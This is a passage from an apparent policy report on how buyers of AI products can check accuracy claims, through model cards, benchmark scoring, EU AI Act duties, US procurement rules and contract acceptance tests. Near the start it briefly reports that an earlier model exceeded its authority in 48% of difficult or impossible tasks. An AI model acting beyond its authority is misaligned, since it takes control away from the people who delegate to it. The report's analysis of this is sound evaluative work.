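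OpenAI's material on GPT-6 Astra shows why a buyer should read the card alongside the advertising. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cites a test in which an earlier model exceeded its authority 48% of the time when a task was difficult or impossible, compared with 0% for Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a note, added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The sentence about delegating tasks has no such warning. The 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials.

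Developers' scores are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% on the same test with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% without it. Astra's score is slightly below the first figure and far above the second, so a buyer has to check which scoring rule each company used. The buyer also has to check which release of the tasks each company used, because Anthropic notes that scores on different releases aren't comparable.

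Cards can also change after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting it had reported as the model's best on one benchmark. A buyer who relies on a card should keep a dated copy. Other limits appear in technical guides that a buyer may never read. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for instance, has advice for developers whose agent stops before finishing its work, a problem that would matter to a company leaving it to process a month of invoices overnight.

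### When another company builds the product

Most buyers of invoice software never deal with the company that developed the model. They buy from a firm that has added its own document reader, instructions and checks, all of which affect the result. If the document reader garbles 5% of invoice totals beyond recovery, even a perfect model will get those totals wrong. But if the product has a person review every invoice that doesn't add up, it could be more reliable than the model alone.

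*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a new reporting format, notes that the original guidance on model cards predates today's general-purpose models. It also discusses a format that documents whole AI services, and argues for keeping evidence about the underlying model separate from the properties of the service around it. A card for Fable 5.1 cannot make that separation for an invoice product, because Anthropic doesn't know which document reader the seller will use.

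The evidence is spread among several companies. The developer has test results for the model with its own settings, the seller has the complete product and perhaps a record of customers' corrections, and the buyer has the invoices. Before a sale, usually only the seller can test the whole product on many cases, but it may need the developer's help to understand the results because the developer controls parts of the service that the seller can't see.

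In the Toolathlon test, safety filters stopped Fable 5.1 in 11 of 324 attempts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, did some or all of the work instead. Customers of a product "powered by Fable 5.1" could therefore sometimes get answers from another model. The substitution happened in only 3.4% of attempts, but a seller claiming 99% accuracy would need to know how well the older model performs.

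A seller has more control with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The seller can keep the same version for years and repeat the developer's tests with its own scaffold. It also has to do more of the checking, since nobody else will notice if a new document reader makes the product worse.

### What EU law makes developers pass on

The EU AI Act partly addresses this gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must give information to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. This information must help those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own obligations under the Act. *Recital 101*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that developers should keep the documentation up to date.

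ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents the law requires, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and how the model works with outside software. None of these is an error rate, so a developer could list "document analysis" as an intended task without stating how often the model misreads a document.

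The wider duty to explain "capabilities and limitations" gives a seller a stronger argument. If a developer knows that its model often confuses invoice dates with payment dates, it would be hard to give a good understanding of the model's limits without mentioning this. But the duty doesn't clearly oblige the developer to look for such errors. The documentation also goes to the company building the product, so the buyer may never see it.

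The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, leaves some room for documentation to improve. In the transparency chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, companies that sign the code recognise that they may need to account for changes in technology and the market to keep the information useful to firms building on their models. If sellers began to ask for results on particular tasks, developers might start to treat them as normal documentation.

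Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the duty to inform firms downstream doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A seller using an exempt model can test it freely, but may have to work out its limits without the developer's help.

### How much developers disclose

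*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. Its researchers chose the items to check, had outside reviewers and an advisory board examine them, and contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports on six more. They sent each company its scores and considered its response before finalizing the scores.

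The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and two smaller developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also did well. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged about 36. IBM's result suggests that other companies could disclose far more, although disclosure may be easier for a developer with different customers and fewer commercial secrets.

The index measures how much a company discloses across three broad areas, not how accurate its models are. A company could score high while publishing little about invoices or contracts. The scores also predate all the 2026 cards, so some companies may have improved since.

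*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that would be more useful for checking a specific claim. It links reported scores to information about each benchmark and to records of individual runs, including the prompts, answers and settings. It also shows different views to different readers and continuously tracks how much developers report. An invoice company could use the run records to see whether its own set-up resembles the tested one. But the format is deliberately permissive, so a developer could still leave out information it prefers not to report.

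### Testing the advertised uses

Developers can argue convincingly that they can't test a general-purpose model for every use. Customers will use it for jobs the developer hasn't thought of, and a result on one customer's documents may not apply to another's. Even if Fable 5.1 had been perfectly tested on invoices, the seller would still have to test its own product. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for this by letting developers define a model's intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they liked.

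But developers choose which uses to advertise, and they advertise far fewer than are possible. In the page description for *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic promises "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". "Finance" is too broad to test, but Anthropic could pick a few common jobs within it, such as matching invoices to orders, and publish a separate result for each.

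The amount of testing would be reasonable for a large developer. About 1,000 independent cases are enough to estimate a success rate to within roughly three percentage points. Anthropic's five runs of 1,235 legal tasks came to 6,175 attempts, enough to test six jobs on 1,000 cases each. Writing new cases and checking the answers would cost more than running the model, but a developer could share that cost with the companies that build on its model.

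A rule that covered only advertised uses would reward vagueness, much as the puffery exception does. Developers could avoid testing by dropping "finance" from their launch pages and calling the model "our most capable yet". But their advertising would be somewhat less persuasive, and a seller promoting an invoice product would still have to name the job.

### Whether a card's statements are claims

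The FTC's test for deceptive advertising doesn't seem to exempt a statement because it appears in a card. A developer that sends business customers to its card to compare models would have trouble arguing that the scores don't matter to those customers. But the cases against Workado, DoNotPay, Evolv and IntelliVision all concerned marketing, so it is uncertain how the FTC would treat a card.

A buyer may also assume that a statement in a card covers more than it does. "Fable 5.1 fully passed 19.1% of the tasks in the Legal Agent Benchmark" is a claim about one test with one set-up. It would be false if Anthropic had left out bad runs, but it could still be true if a law firm's contract tool failed nine times in ten. If the tool's maker advertised it with the 90.8% figure, the maker would be making a new claim about its own product, and the card would be poor evidence for that claim.

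Holding developers to what their cards say could make them more careful, but it could also make them publish less. Most cards are voluntary, so a company that fears a lawsuit over every number may remove the unflattering ones. An honest developer can probably protect itself best by describing each test precisely, since a narrow statement is easier to support. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies", which would be difficult if nobody could hold the developer to what it had written.

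## Performance terms in public and private purchasing

A purchase contract can define the buyer's own task, set a minimum accuracy for it, and entitle the buyer to a refund if the product falls short. Advertisements and model cards rarely do any of this. The best time to demand proof is before signing, while several vendors are still competing for the contract. A buyer can also test the product on delivery and during use, and make renewal depend on the results.

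### Tests before the award

The US government publishes its purchasing rules, so outsiders can see what a very large buyer asks for. The main rules on AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, but not to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

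| Stage | What agencies do under M-25-22 | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Describe the results they need, and how they will measure them | Strongly encouraged |
| Market research | See demonstrations and run tests in realistic conditions | Should, where practicable |
| Choosing a vendor | Test the proposed products | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Contract | Secure the right to evaluate performance regularly, such as every quarter | Must |
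| Contract | Make new versions meet a performance standard, or return to the old one | Encouraged |
| Use | Review whether the product is worth its cost and risk | Should, to the extent practicable |
| Exit | Set criteria for ending use | Should, where practicable |

Agencies have to test products, but OMB only encourages them to set a standard the product must meet. Suppose an agency tests software that reads benefit forms, finds that it gets 88% right, and buys it. If accuracy later falls to 80% and the contract contains no minimum, the agency may have no remedy, even if it has measured the drop accurately.

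The rules on test data are stricter. An agency that runs its own evaluation must choose the data itself. The data should be as similar as possible to what the product will handle in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. These rules address two common faults of benchmarks, leaked questions and unrepresentative tasks. Keeping the data from the vendor is harder when the software runs on the vendor's servers, because those servers have to receive the forms to read them. The agency could run the test on its own network, an option OMB tells agencies to consider, or use each batch of forms only once.

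An agency can also let the vendor do the testing, but must monitor the tests closely. If feasible, the results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them.

A lot of everyday software falls outside these rules. OMB exempts common commercial products that have AI embedded in them but also do substantial work without it. An accounting package with a built-in invoice reader could therefore be exempt, while a separate invoice reader that does the same job would not be.

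### What a demonstration can hide

Many buyers score what they see in demonstrations. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel of technical and business staff watched the vendors demonstrate three kinds of banking work and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including memory, planning and tool use.

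The nine scores rose and fell together very closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of scores is, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. The rank correlation with the total score was at least 0.93 for every quality except ease of use, where it was 0.66. Ali and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. They estimate that the panel measured about one and a half qualities instead of nine.

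Some of the agreement may be real, since a company with better engineers could be better at most things. Averaging several people's scores also smooths out their disagreements. The bank can't tell how much of the agreement is real because it didn't keep each person's scores, and the panel had no measured success rates to compare the scores with. In the credit-risk exercise, the panel deliberately judged how well platforms adapted to a specialised field, not whether their output was correct.

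One of the nine qualities was "quantitative performance", meaning the evidence of accuracy, speed and cost. The top platform scored 8.11 for it, but nobody could convert that score into an error rate.

The panel's scores could still support a shortlist, because the platforms fell into three groups that stayed the same when Ali and colleagues changed the weights. For the final choice, they propose that platforms first meet set requirements and that buyers measure reliability over repeated runs. They also recommend asking vendors for evaluation reports and records of what the agents did, instead of accepting verbal assurances.

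### What the rules on language models add

In December 2025, the White House issued a second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). It carries out an executive order requiring language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs.

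OMB notes that these cards often include benchmark scores, but it doesn't require agencies to insist on a particular score. An agency that wants more evidence may ask for the vendor's results on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

An agency buying a form reader might learn from the December documents how well the underlying model did on a general test of document reading, with the developer's settings. The April test would show how often the product misread the agency's own forms. A vendor could supply everything on the December list without testing its product on a single form. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

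But the December memorandum adds to the April one, so agencies still have to test. It also lets agencies ask a vendor that didn't develop the model what it changed, such as the instructions or filters, so they can judge how far the developer's scores apply. Agencies can also use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the tender includes suitable criteria. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

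### The government's own benchmarks

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies buy from, published a draft contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Most of the draft dealt with data and ownership, but it also gave the government the right to run automated tests on a vendor's system at any time, using the government's own benchmarks. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chose.

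In one way, this would be better evidence than a model card, because the government would test the system as set up for its own users. The vendor would have to provide the tools to run the tests, while the government could keep the questions and methods secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training their products on the questions, but it also stops them from finding mistakes in the answer key.

The list did not include accuracy on a particular task. An agency could test its form reader under "other factors", but the draft did not require it to and set no minimum accuracy. Vendors also had to check their systems' outputs regularly against verified facts, but this excluded "Data Outputs", the draft's term for what the system produces under the contract. A vendor could therefore meet this requirement without checking any of the agency's forms. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic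 Safeguarding of Data* quotes the same exclusion from the next version.

GSA published that version in June 2026 after heavy criticism from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that it would apply only when a language model processed government data, and not when the model was incidental to the contract or embedded in a common commercial product. The government kept the right to run unannounced tests and would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that vendors would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they owed the government anything for a terminated contract.

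The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an approved departure from its normal regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. Formal rulemaking is still to come. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can still run automated tests for the same four qualities and "other factors", and can suspend use of a model at any time. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy. This commits them only to trying, so a vendor could comply even if its product misread one form in ten.

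If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. An agency that also wants a refund for poor accuracy would be wise to write one into its contract.

Some critics are still uneasy about what the government will test for. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Vendors can't prepare for a test of ideological content unless the term is defined.

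Public buyers in the European Union can also start from the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems has an annex in which the parties describe the system's accuracy and how they measure it. The annex is useful only if the buyer fills it in precisely.

### What private contracts usually promise

A private buyer has no memorandum to rely on, so its protection depends mostly on the contract it negotiates. The strongest protection is usually a warranty, a contractual promise that a statement about the product is true. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement can become a warranty even if the seller never uses the word. But courts don't always treat online software as goods, and many contracts exclude promises made outside the written document. A company that chooses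 an invoice reader because the vendor promised 99% accuracy on its website should have that figure written into the contract.

Many standard software contracts, by contrast, provide the product "as is", and AI vendors commonly add that outputs may be wrong and that customers should check them. The advice is sensible, but under these terms a vendor can advertise a product as 99% accurate without promising any level of accuracy in the contract.

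Service levels can also give false comfort when they measure only availability. A promise of 99.9% uptime limits outages to about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but software could keep that promise while misreading every invoice.

Even a vendor that promises accuracy will normally cap its liability, often at one year's fees. Suppose a company pays $30,000 a year to process 100,000 invoices, and the software turns out to be 97% accurate instead of the promised 99%. If each of the 2,000 extra errors costs $20 to find and fix, the company loses $40,000, and a full refund still leaves it $10,000 short. A cap isn't unreasonable, since a vendor charging 30 cents an invoice can't insure its customers against every mistaken payment. But the buyer should work out the likely loss before accepting one.

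Insurance can cover some of the difference. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell policies that pay out when AI performs worse than promised. These are most useful when the vendor is a young company that couldn't afford the refunds it has promised. The insurer also has good reason to examine the vendor's tests, because its own money is at stake. The policy needs to define performance as precisely as a warranty would, because an insurer can't price a promise of "highly accurate" results or tell when the vendor has broken it.

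### From "99%" to an acceptance test

A vendor's claim that its software reads 99% of invoice totals correctly could become a contract term like this:

> Version 3 of the software will read the total payable correctly to the cent, without human correction, on at least 99% of the buyer's invoices. To test this, the buyer will draw 2,000 invoices at random from those it received in the past six months, none of which the supplier has seen. Two of the buyer's staff will independently record the correct totals. A wrong or missing total counts as an error. The buyer will accept the software if it makes no more than 12 errors. If it makes more, the supplier has 30 days to improve it and take a second test on 2,000 other invoices, with a limit of 10 errors. If it fails again, the buyer may cancel and recover all fees paid.

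Counting missing totals as errors stops the software from passing by skipping difficult invoices. Drawing the sample at random from the buyer's own invoices includes handwritten and foreign ones in roughly their usual proportion. If each total takes a minute to record, two people would need about 67 hours combined, which is a manageable amount of work for a company with 100,000 invoices a year.

The vendor will probably object to the limit of 12 errors. At 99% accuracy, the software should make about 20 errors in 2,000 invoices, so a product that exactly matched the claim would almost always fail. The limit is lower because the buyer wants strong evidence that accuracy is at least 99%. A vendor could reply that the buyer should reject the software only if there is strong evidence that accuracy is below 99%, which would mean allowing 28 errors. The choice of limit decides who bears the risk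 of an unlucky test:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing with up to 12 errors | With up to 20 errors | With up to 28 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 4% | 56% | 97% |
| 98.5% | under 1% | 3% | 40% |
| 98% | under 1% | under 1% | 3% |

The strict limit makes sense when errors are expensive and the vendor can comfortably exceed 99% accuracy. A limit of 20 is a reasonable compromise for many purchases, because software that is 98.5% accurate would still nearly always fail the test. The parties should agree on the limit before anyone sees a result.

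The second test allows fewer errors to offset the extra chance to pass. If both tests allowed 12 errors, software that was exactly 99% accurate and hadn't improved would have about an 8% chance of passing one of them. Allowing only 10 on the second test keeps the overall chance just under 5%.

### Monitoring, new versions and exit

An acceptance test covers one version on one set of invoices, so the contract should also provide for later checks, which can be smaller. Each quarter, the buyer might check 500 random invoices and repeat the full test if it found more than 10 errors. A quarterly check would trigger the full test nearly nine times in ten if accuracy had fallen to 97%, but only about once in a hundred times if accuracy were still 99%.

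Buyers should test a new version before it replaces the old one. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both versions for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. That is enough time to run both on the same invoices. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if the new one falls below the agreed standard.

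If a vendor's product depends on another company's language model, that company may retire the model, and the vendor may then have no way to go back to an earlier version. A buyer should ask about this before signing. OMB tells agencies to make sure that the components they need to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary.

The right to cancel is also less useful if switching vendors is expensive. A company with five years of invoices in a format that only one product can read may put up with many errors. M-25-22 therefore requires terms against vendor lock-in, such as the right to move data to another system. The buyer should also keep its test invoices and their checked totals to test the next vendor's product.

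### Buyers who cannot negotiate

One objection to stricter rules on accuracy claims is that business buyers can protect themselves. A bank or government agency can hire experts, test products on its own data and refuse to sign a bad contract. Extra requirements can also drive vendors away. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that parts of the GSA clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

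Large buyers have the power to demand proof from vendors. The GSA clause overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's standard online agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But buyers may not use that power well. The bank that compared ten agent platforms had an innovation laboratory and a panel with wide-ranging expertise, and it still based its scores on demonstrations.

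Small buyers lack most of these advantages. A dental practice usually has to accept the vendor's online terms or do without the product. It has no one to design a test, and if it receives 100 invoices a month, it would need 20 months to collect 2,000. It also can't easily learn from what larger buyers have found. M-25-22 directed GSA to set up an online collection of AI purchasing resources for federal agencies only, which could include standard contract clauses. Contracts can't stop agencies from sharing test results internally, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish any.

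A small buyer can still catch a large exaggeration. If the practice tries the software on 100 of its own invoices and rejects it for making more than three errors, it has a better than 99% chance of rejecting a product that is really 90% accurate, and only about a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting one that is 99% accurate. However, a product that is 97% accurate would pass about 65% of the time, and the practice would then have three times as many errors as the vendor promised.

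## Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

Small buyers can rarely negotiate an accuracy figure into a contract. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require sellers to declare one, but only for systems it classes as high-risk and not before December 2027.

### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of what they do. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in fields that include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. One listed use is filtering job applications. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU product-safety law. An MRI scanner is one example, and an AI melanoma detector would probably be another.

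A tool with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only converts CVs into a standard layout. Its provider, the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market, must then document why the tool is exempt and register it. A tool that scores applicants can't use this exemption, because the Act always treats profiling people for a listed use as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines on which tools count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

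An employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, though a chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could paste CVs into it. As the provider, the employer would have to test the system and declare its accuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the chatbot's developer to help by explaining known limitations and giving access for testing, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

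### What the provider must declare

Article 15 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which for a CV-screening tool might include applications in a second language. The instructions must include results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

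According to the Act's explanatory introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the right level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers should also avoid misleading statements when they communicate accuracy figures, according to the same introduction, although an introduction can't create a legal duty by itself.

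The provider must give more detail in its technical file. Annex IV requires it to justify its choice of metrics and report expected accuracy, overall and for the groups on whom customers will use the system. The file is for regulators and outside assessors, so a customer has no automatic right to see it. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form.

Measuring accuracy by group can require data that the provider doesn't have. CVs rarely state ethnicity, for example, and EU privacy law restricts the use of ethnicity data. The amended Act allows providers to use such data to find and correct bias when nothing else would work, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An inspector may therefore be unable to repeat the test later.

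"Accuracy" here also means more than the share of answers that are right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's request for technical standards, which defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy.

### Two declared figures for one CV-screening tool

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the pass mark. They use melanoma detection as their example, but the provider of a CV-screening tool faces the same choices.

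Suppose a provider tests its tool on 5,000 past applications. A panel of recruiters has read each one in full and judged 500 of the applicants qualified, including 100 who had taken a career break. The tool gives every application a score and passes those above a cut-off to the employer. The provider is considering two cut-offs:

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants passed, of 500 | 400 | 454 |
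| Unqualified applicants passed, of 4,500 | 200 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 81% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 91% |
| Sensitivity for applicants with career breaks | 60% | 78% |
| Precision | 67% | 34% |

Which cut-off looks better depends on the metric. Accuracy is better at the higher one, although the tool then rejects one in five qualified applicants. At the lower cut-off, it rejects fewer than one in ten qualified applicants, but its accuracy is below the 90% that a tool would score by rejecting everyone.

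A provider that combines several metrics into one number must also decide how much each should count. At the higher cut-off, the provider could report an F1 score of 73%, which combines sensitivity and precision, or a balanced accuracy of 88%, which averages sensitivity and specificity. Neither figure would show how the tool treats people with career breaks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting metrics separately is more transparent, but the provider still has to decide how to trade them off when it sets a pass mark for each.

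The provider could instead weigh the errors directly. The lower cut-off prevents 54 wrongful rejections, but recruiters have to read 700 more applications from unqualified people. It is the better choice only if a wrongful rejection is at least 13 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. Many people would say it is, because a few minutes of a recruiter's time matter much less than someone's chance at a job. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that putting such different harms on one scale is ethically controversial.

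The figures also depend on whose applications are in the test. People with career breaks make up a fifth of the qualified applicants here. At an employer where they made up half, sensitivity at the higher cut-off would fall from 80% to 72.5%. If someone in the test applied for several jobs, the provider should keep all of that person's applications out of the training data.

The remaining choice is the pass mark, and human performance is a natural starting point. Suppose a recruiter who skims the same 5,000 applications is right 92% of the time and passes 75% of the qualified applicants. One provider might require its tool to be more accurate than the recruiter, so it would choose the higher cut-off and declare "94% accurate". Another might require its tool to pass at least 75% of qualified applicants in each group, so it would choose the lower cut-off. It would declare that the tool passes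 91% of qualified applicants, including 78% of those with career breaks, and that about a third of the people it passes are qualified.

Both providers could justify their choices, but the second has the stronger case. The standards request requires accuracy assessments to consider risks to fundamental rights, and a wrongful rejection harms the applicant, not the employer. Even the second provider should be cautious about its figure for career breaks, because a score of 78 out of 100 only supports a claim of at least 70% with 95% confidence. The pass mark should also depend on how employers use the tool. Missing a qualified applicant does less harm if the tool only sorts the applications and a recruiter still reads every one.

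An employer comparing the two declarations might well prefer the "94% accurate" tool without realising it is the same software with a different cut-off. The Act doesn't require the two providers to use the same metric. The first provider would have to record the 60% figure for applicants with career breaks in its technical file if it treated them as a relevant group, but it might decide the figure wasn't "appropriate" to include in the instructions.

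### The accuracy standard

Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more concrete. Authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may also show compliance in other ways.

The draft standard on accuracy was originally prEN 18229-2. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", with a start date in May 2025. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to cover how to choose, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. They didn't expect it to set acceptable error rates, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and there is no scientific consensus on such limits across fields.

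By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency instead, and didn't list a general standard on accuracy. According to DIN, accuracy became a separate project on 4 August 2026, planned as EN 18229-4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify which cut-off the CV-screening provider should choose.

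The new project may not finish in time. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, took exceptional measures to deliver the AI Act standards by the end of 2026. But according to DIN, its project on the transparency standard started in September 2025, and the German draft is scheduled for January 2027. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would appear around December 2027, just as the first providers have to comply. Work already done for the old Part 2 could speed up the new project.

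More specific standards might help sooner. Committees are working on evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, and on performance measures for classification and recommendation, which would suit a CV-screening tool fairly well. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

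### Who checks the figure

Most providers of systems with a use listed in Annex III will assess their own systems. The Omnibus explains that only the biometric systems in that annex currently need an outside assessor. The provider of a CV-screening tool can therefore choose the metric, test data and pass mark, and decide whether the tool has passed.

For a regulated product such as a medical device, accuracy becomes part of the assessment that product law already requires. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers effectively cannot use this option until there is a standard or specification for accuracy.

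Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids long waits for the few qualified assessors. But it has the same weakness as the FTC's order against Workado, which let the company pick its own testers and data. The Act does at least require providers to prepare their reasoning before an authority asks for it, so an inspector can look for weak justifications without testing the system.

A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €20 million would therefore pay at most €600,000. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

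### The new dates

The accuracy duty was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A provider that sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without declaring its accuracy until it significantly changes the design. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change, but a small adjustment to the cut-off might not. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

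The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This argument is reasonable for small companies. A company that paid for a study in 2026 might have had to pay for another if the standard later required a different method. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted "appropriate" differently.

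But the provider of a CV-screening tool can count how many qualified applicants it rejects, and publish the result, without a European standard. The EU could have kept the original date for declaring accuracy and postponed only the duty to reach an appropriate level. Instead, employers will screen applicants for another 16 months without a right to these figures, and providers have an incentive to launch products before the deadline. The delay may also fail to achieve its purpose if the accuracy standard arrives late.

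### Tools outside the accuracy duty

Most office and consumer software will never have to meet Article 15. An invoice reader, a meeting summariser or a contract-review tool for a company's own lawyers is normally not high-risk, even if a mistake could cost its user a lot of money. The Omnibus also made clear that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or automation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

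Sellers of these tools still have to obey ordinary EU rules against misleading practices, set out in one directive for consumers and another for advertising to businesses. Under both, courts or authorities can require a company to supply evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The vendor of an invoice reader advertised as "99% accurate" could therefore have to produce its tests.

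These powers resemble the FTC's, but they don't depend on whether the company had the evidence when the advertisement ran. They also apply only if the company makes a claim. The provider of a high-risk CV-screening tool will have to declare its accuracy even if it is poor, while the seller of an invoice reader can leave the figure out.

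## What health, finance and hiring regulators ask for

Regulators in medicine, banking and employment have for decades expected evidence that a product or test works for a named use, whether or not the seller advertises a performance figure. They differ greatly in how strong the evidence must be and who has to supply it.

### Clearance for a named use

Much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease is regulated as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company applies to sell a device for an *intended use*, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. If the FDA clears software to move scans of suspected strokes to the top of a specialist's reading list, the company can't sell it as a tool that diagnoses strokes, even if the same algorithm could do both. The FDA can infer the intended use from advertising, so a company that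 advertises uses beyond the cleared one may have to apply again.

Most AI devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. The 510(k) procedure is quicker, but its standard of proof depends partly on how well an older product performed.

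In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its intended use specifies the condition (more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy), the patients (adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy) and the camera, so it comes close to a task-level claim. In the trial, published that year, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, and an outside reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. This independence was valuable because Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the software.

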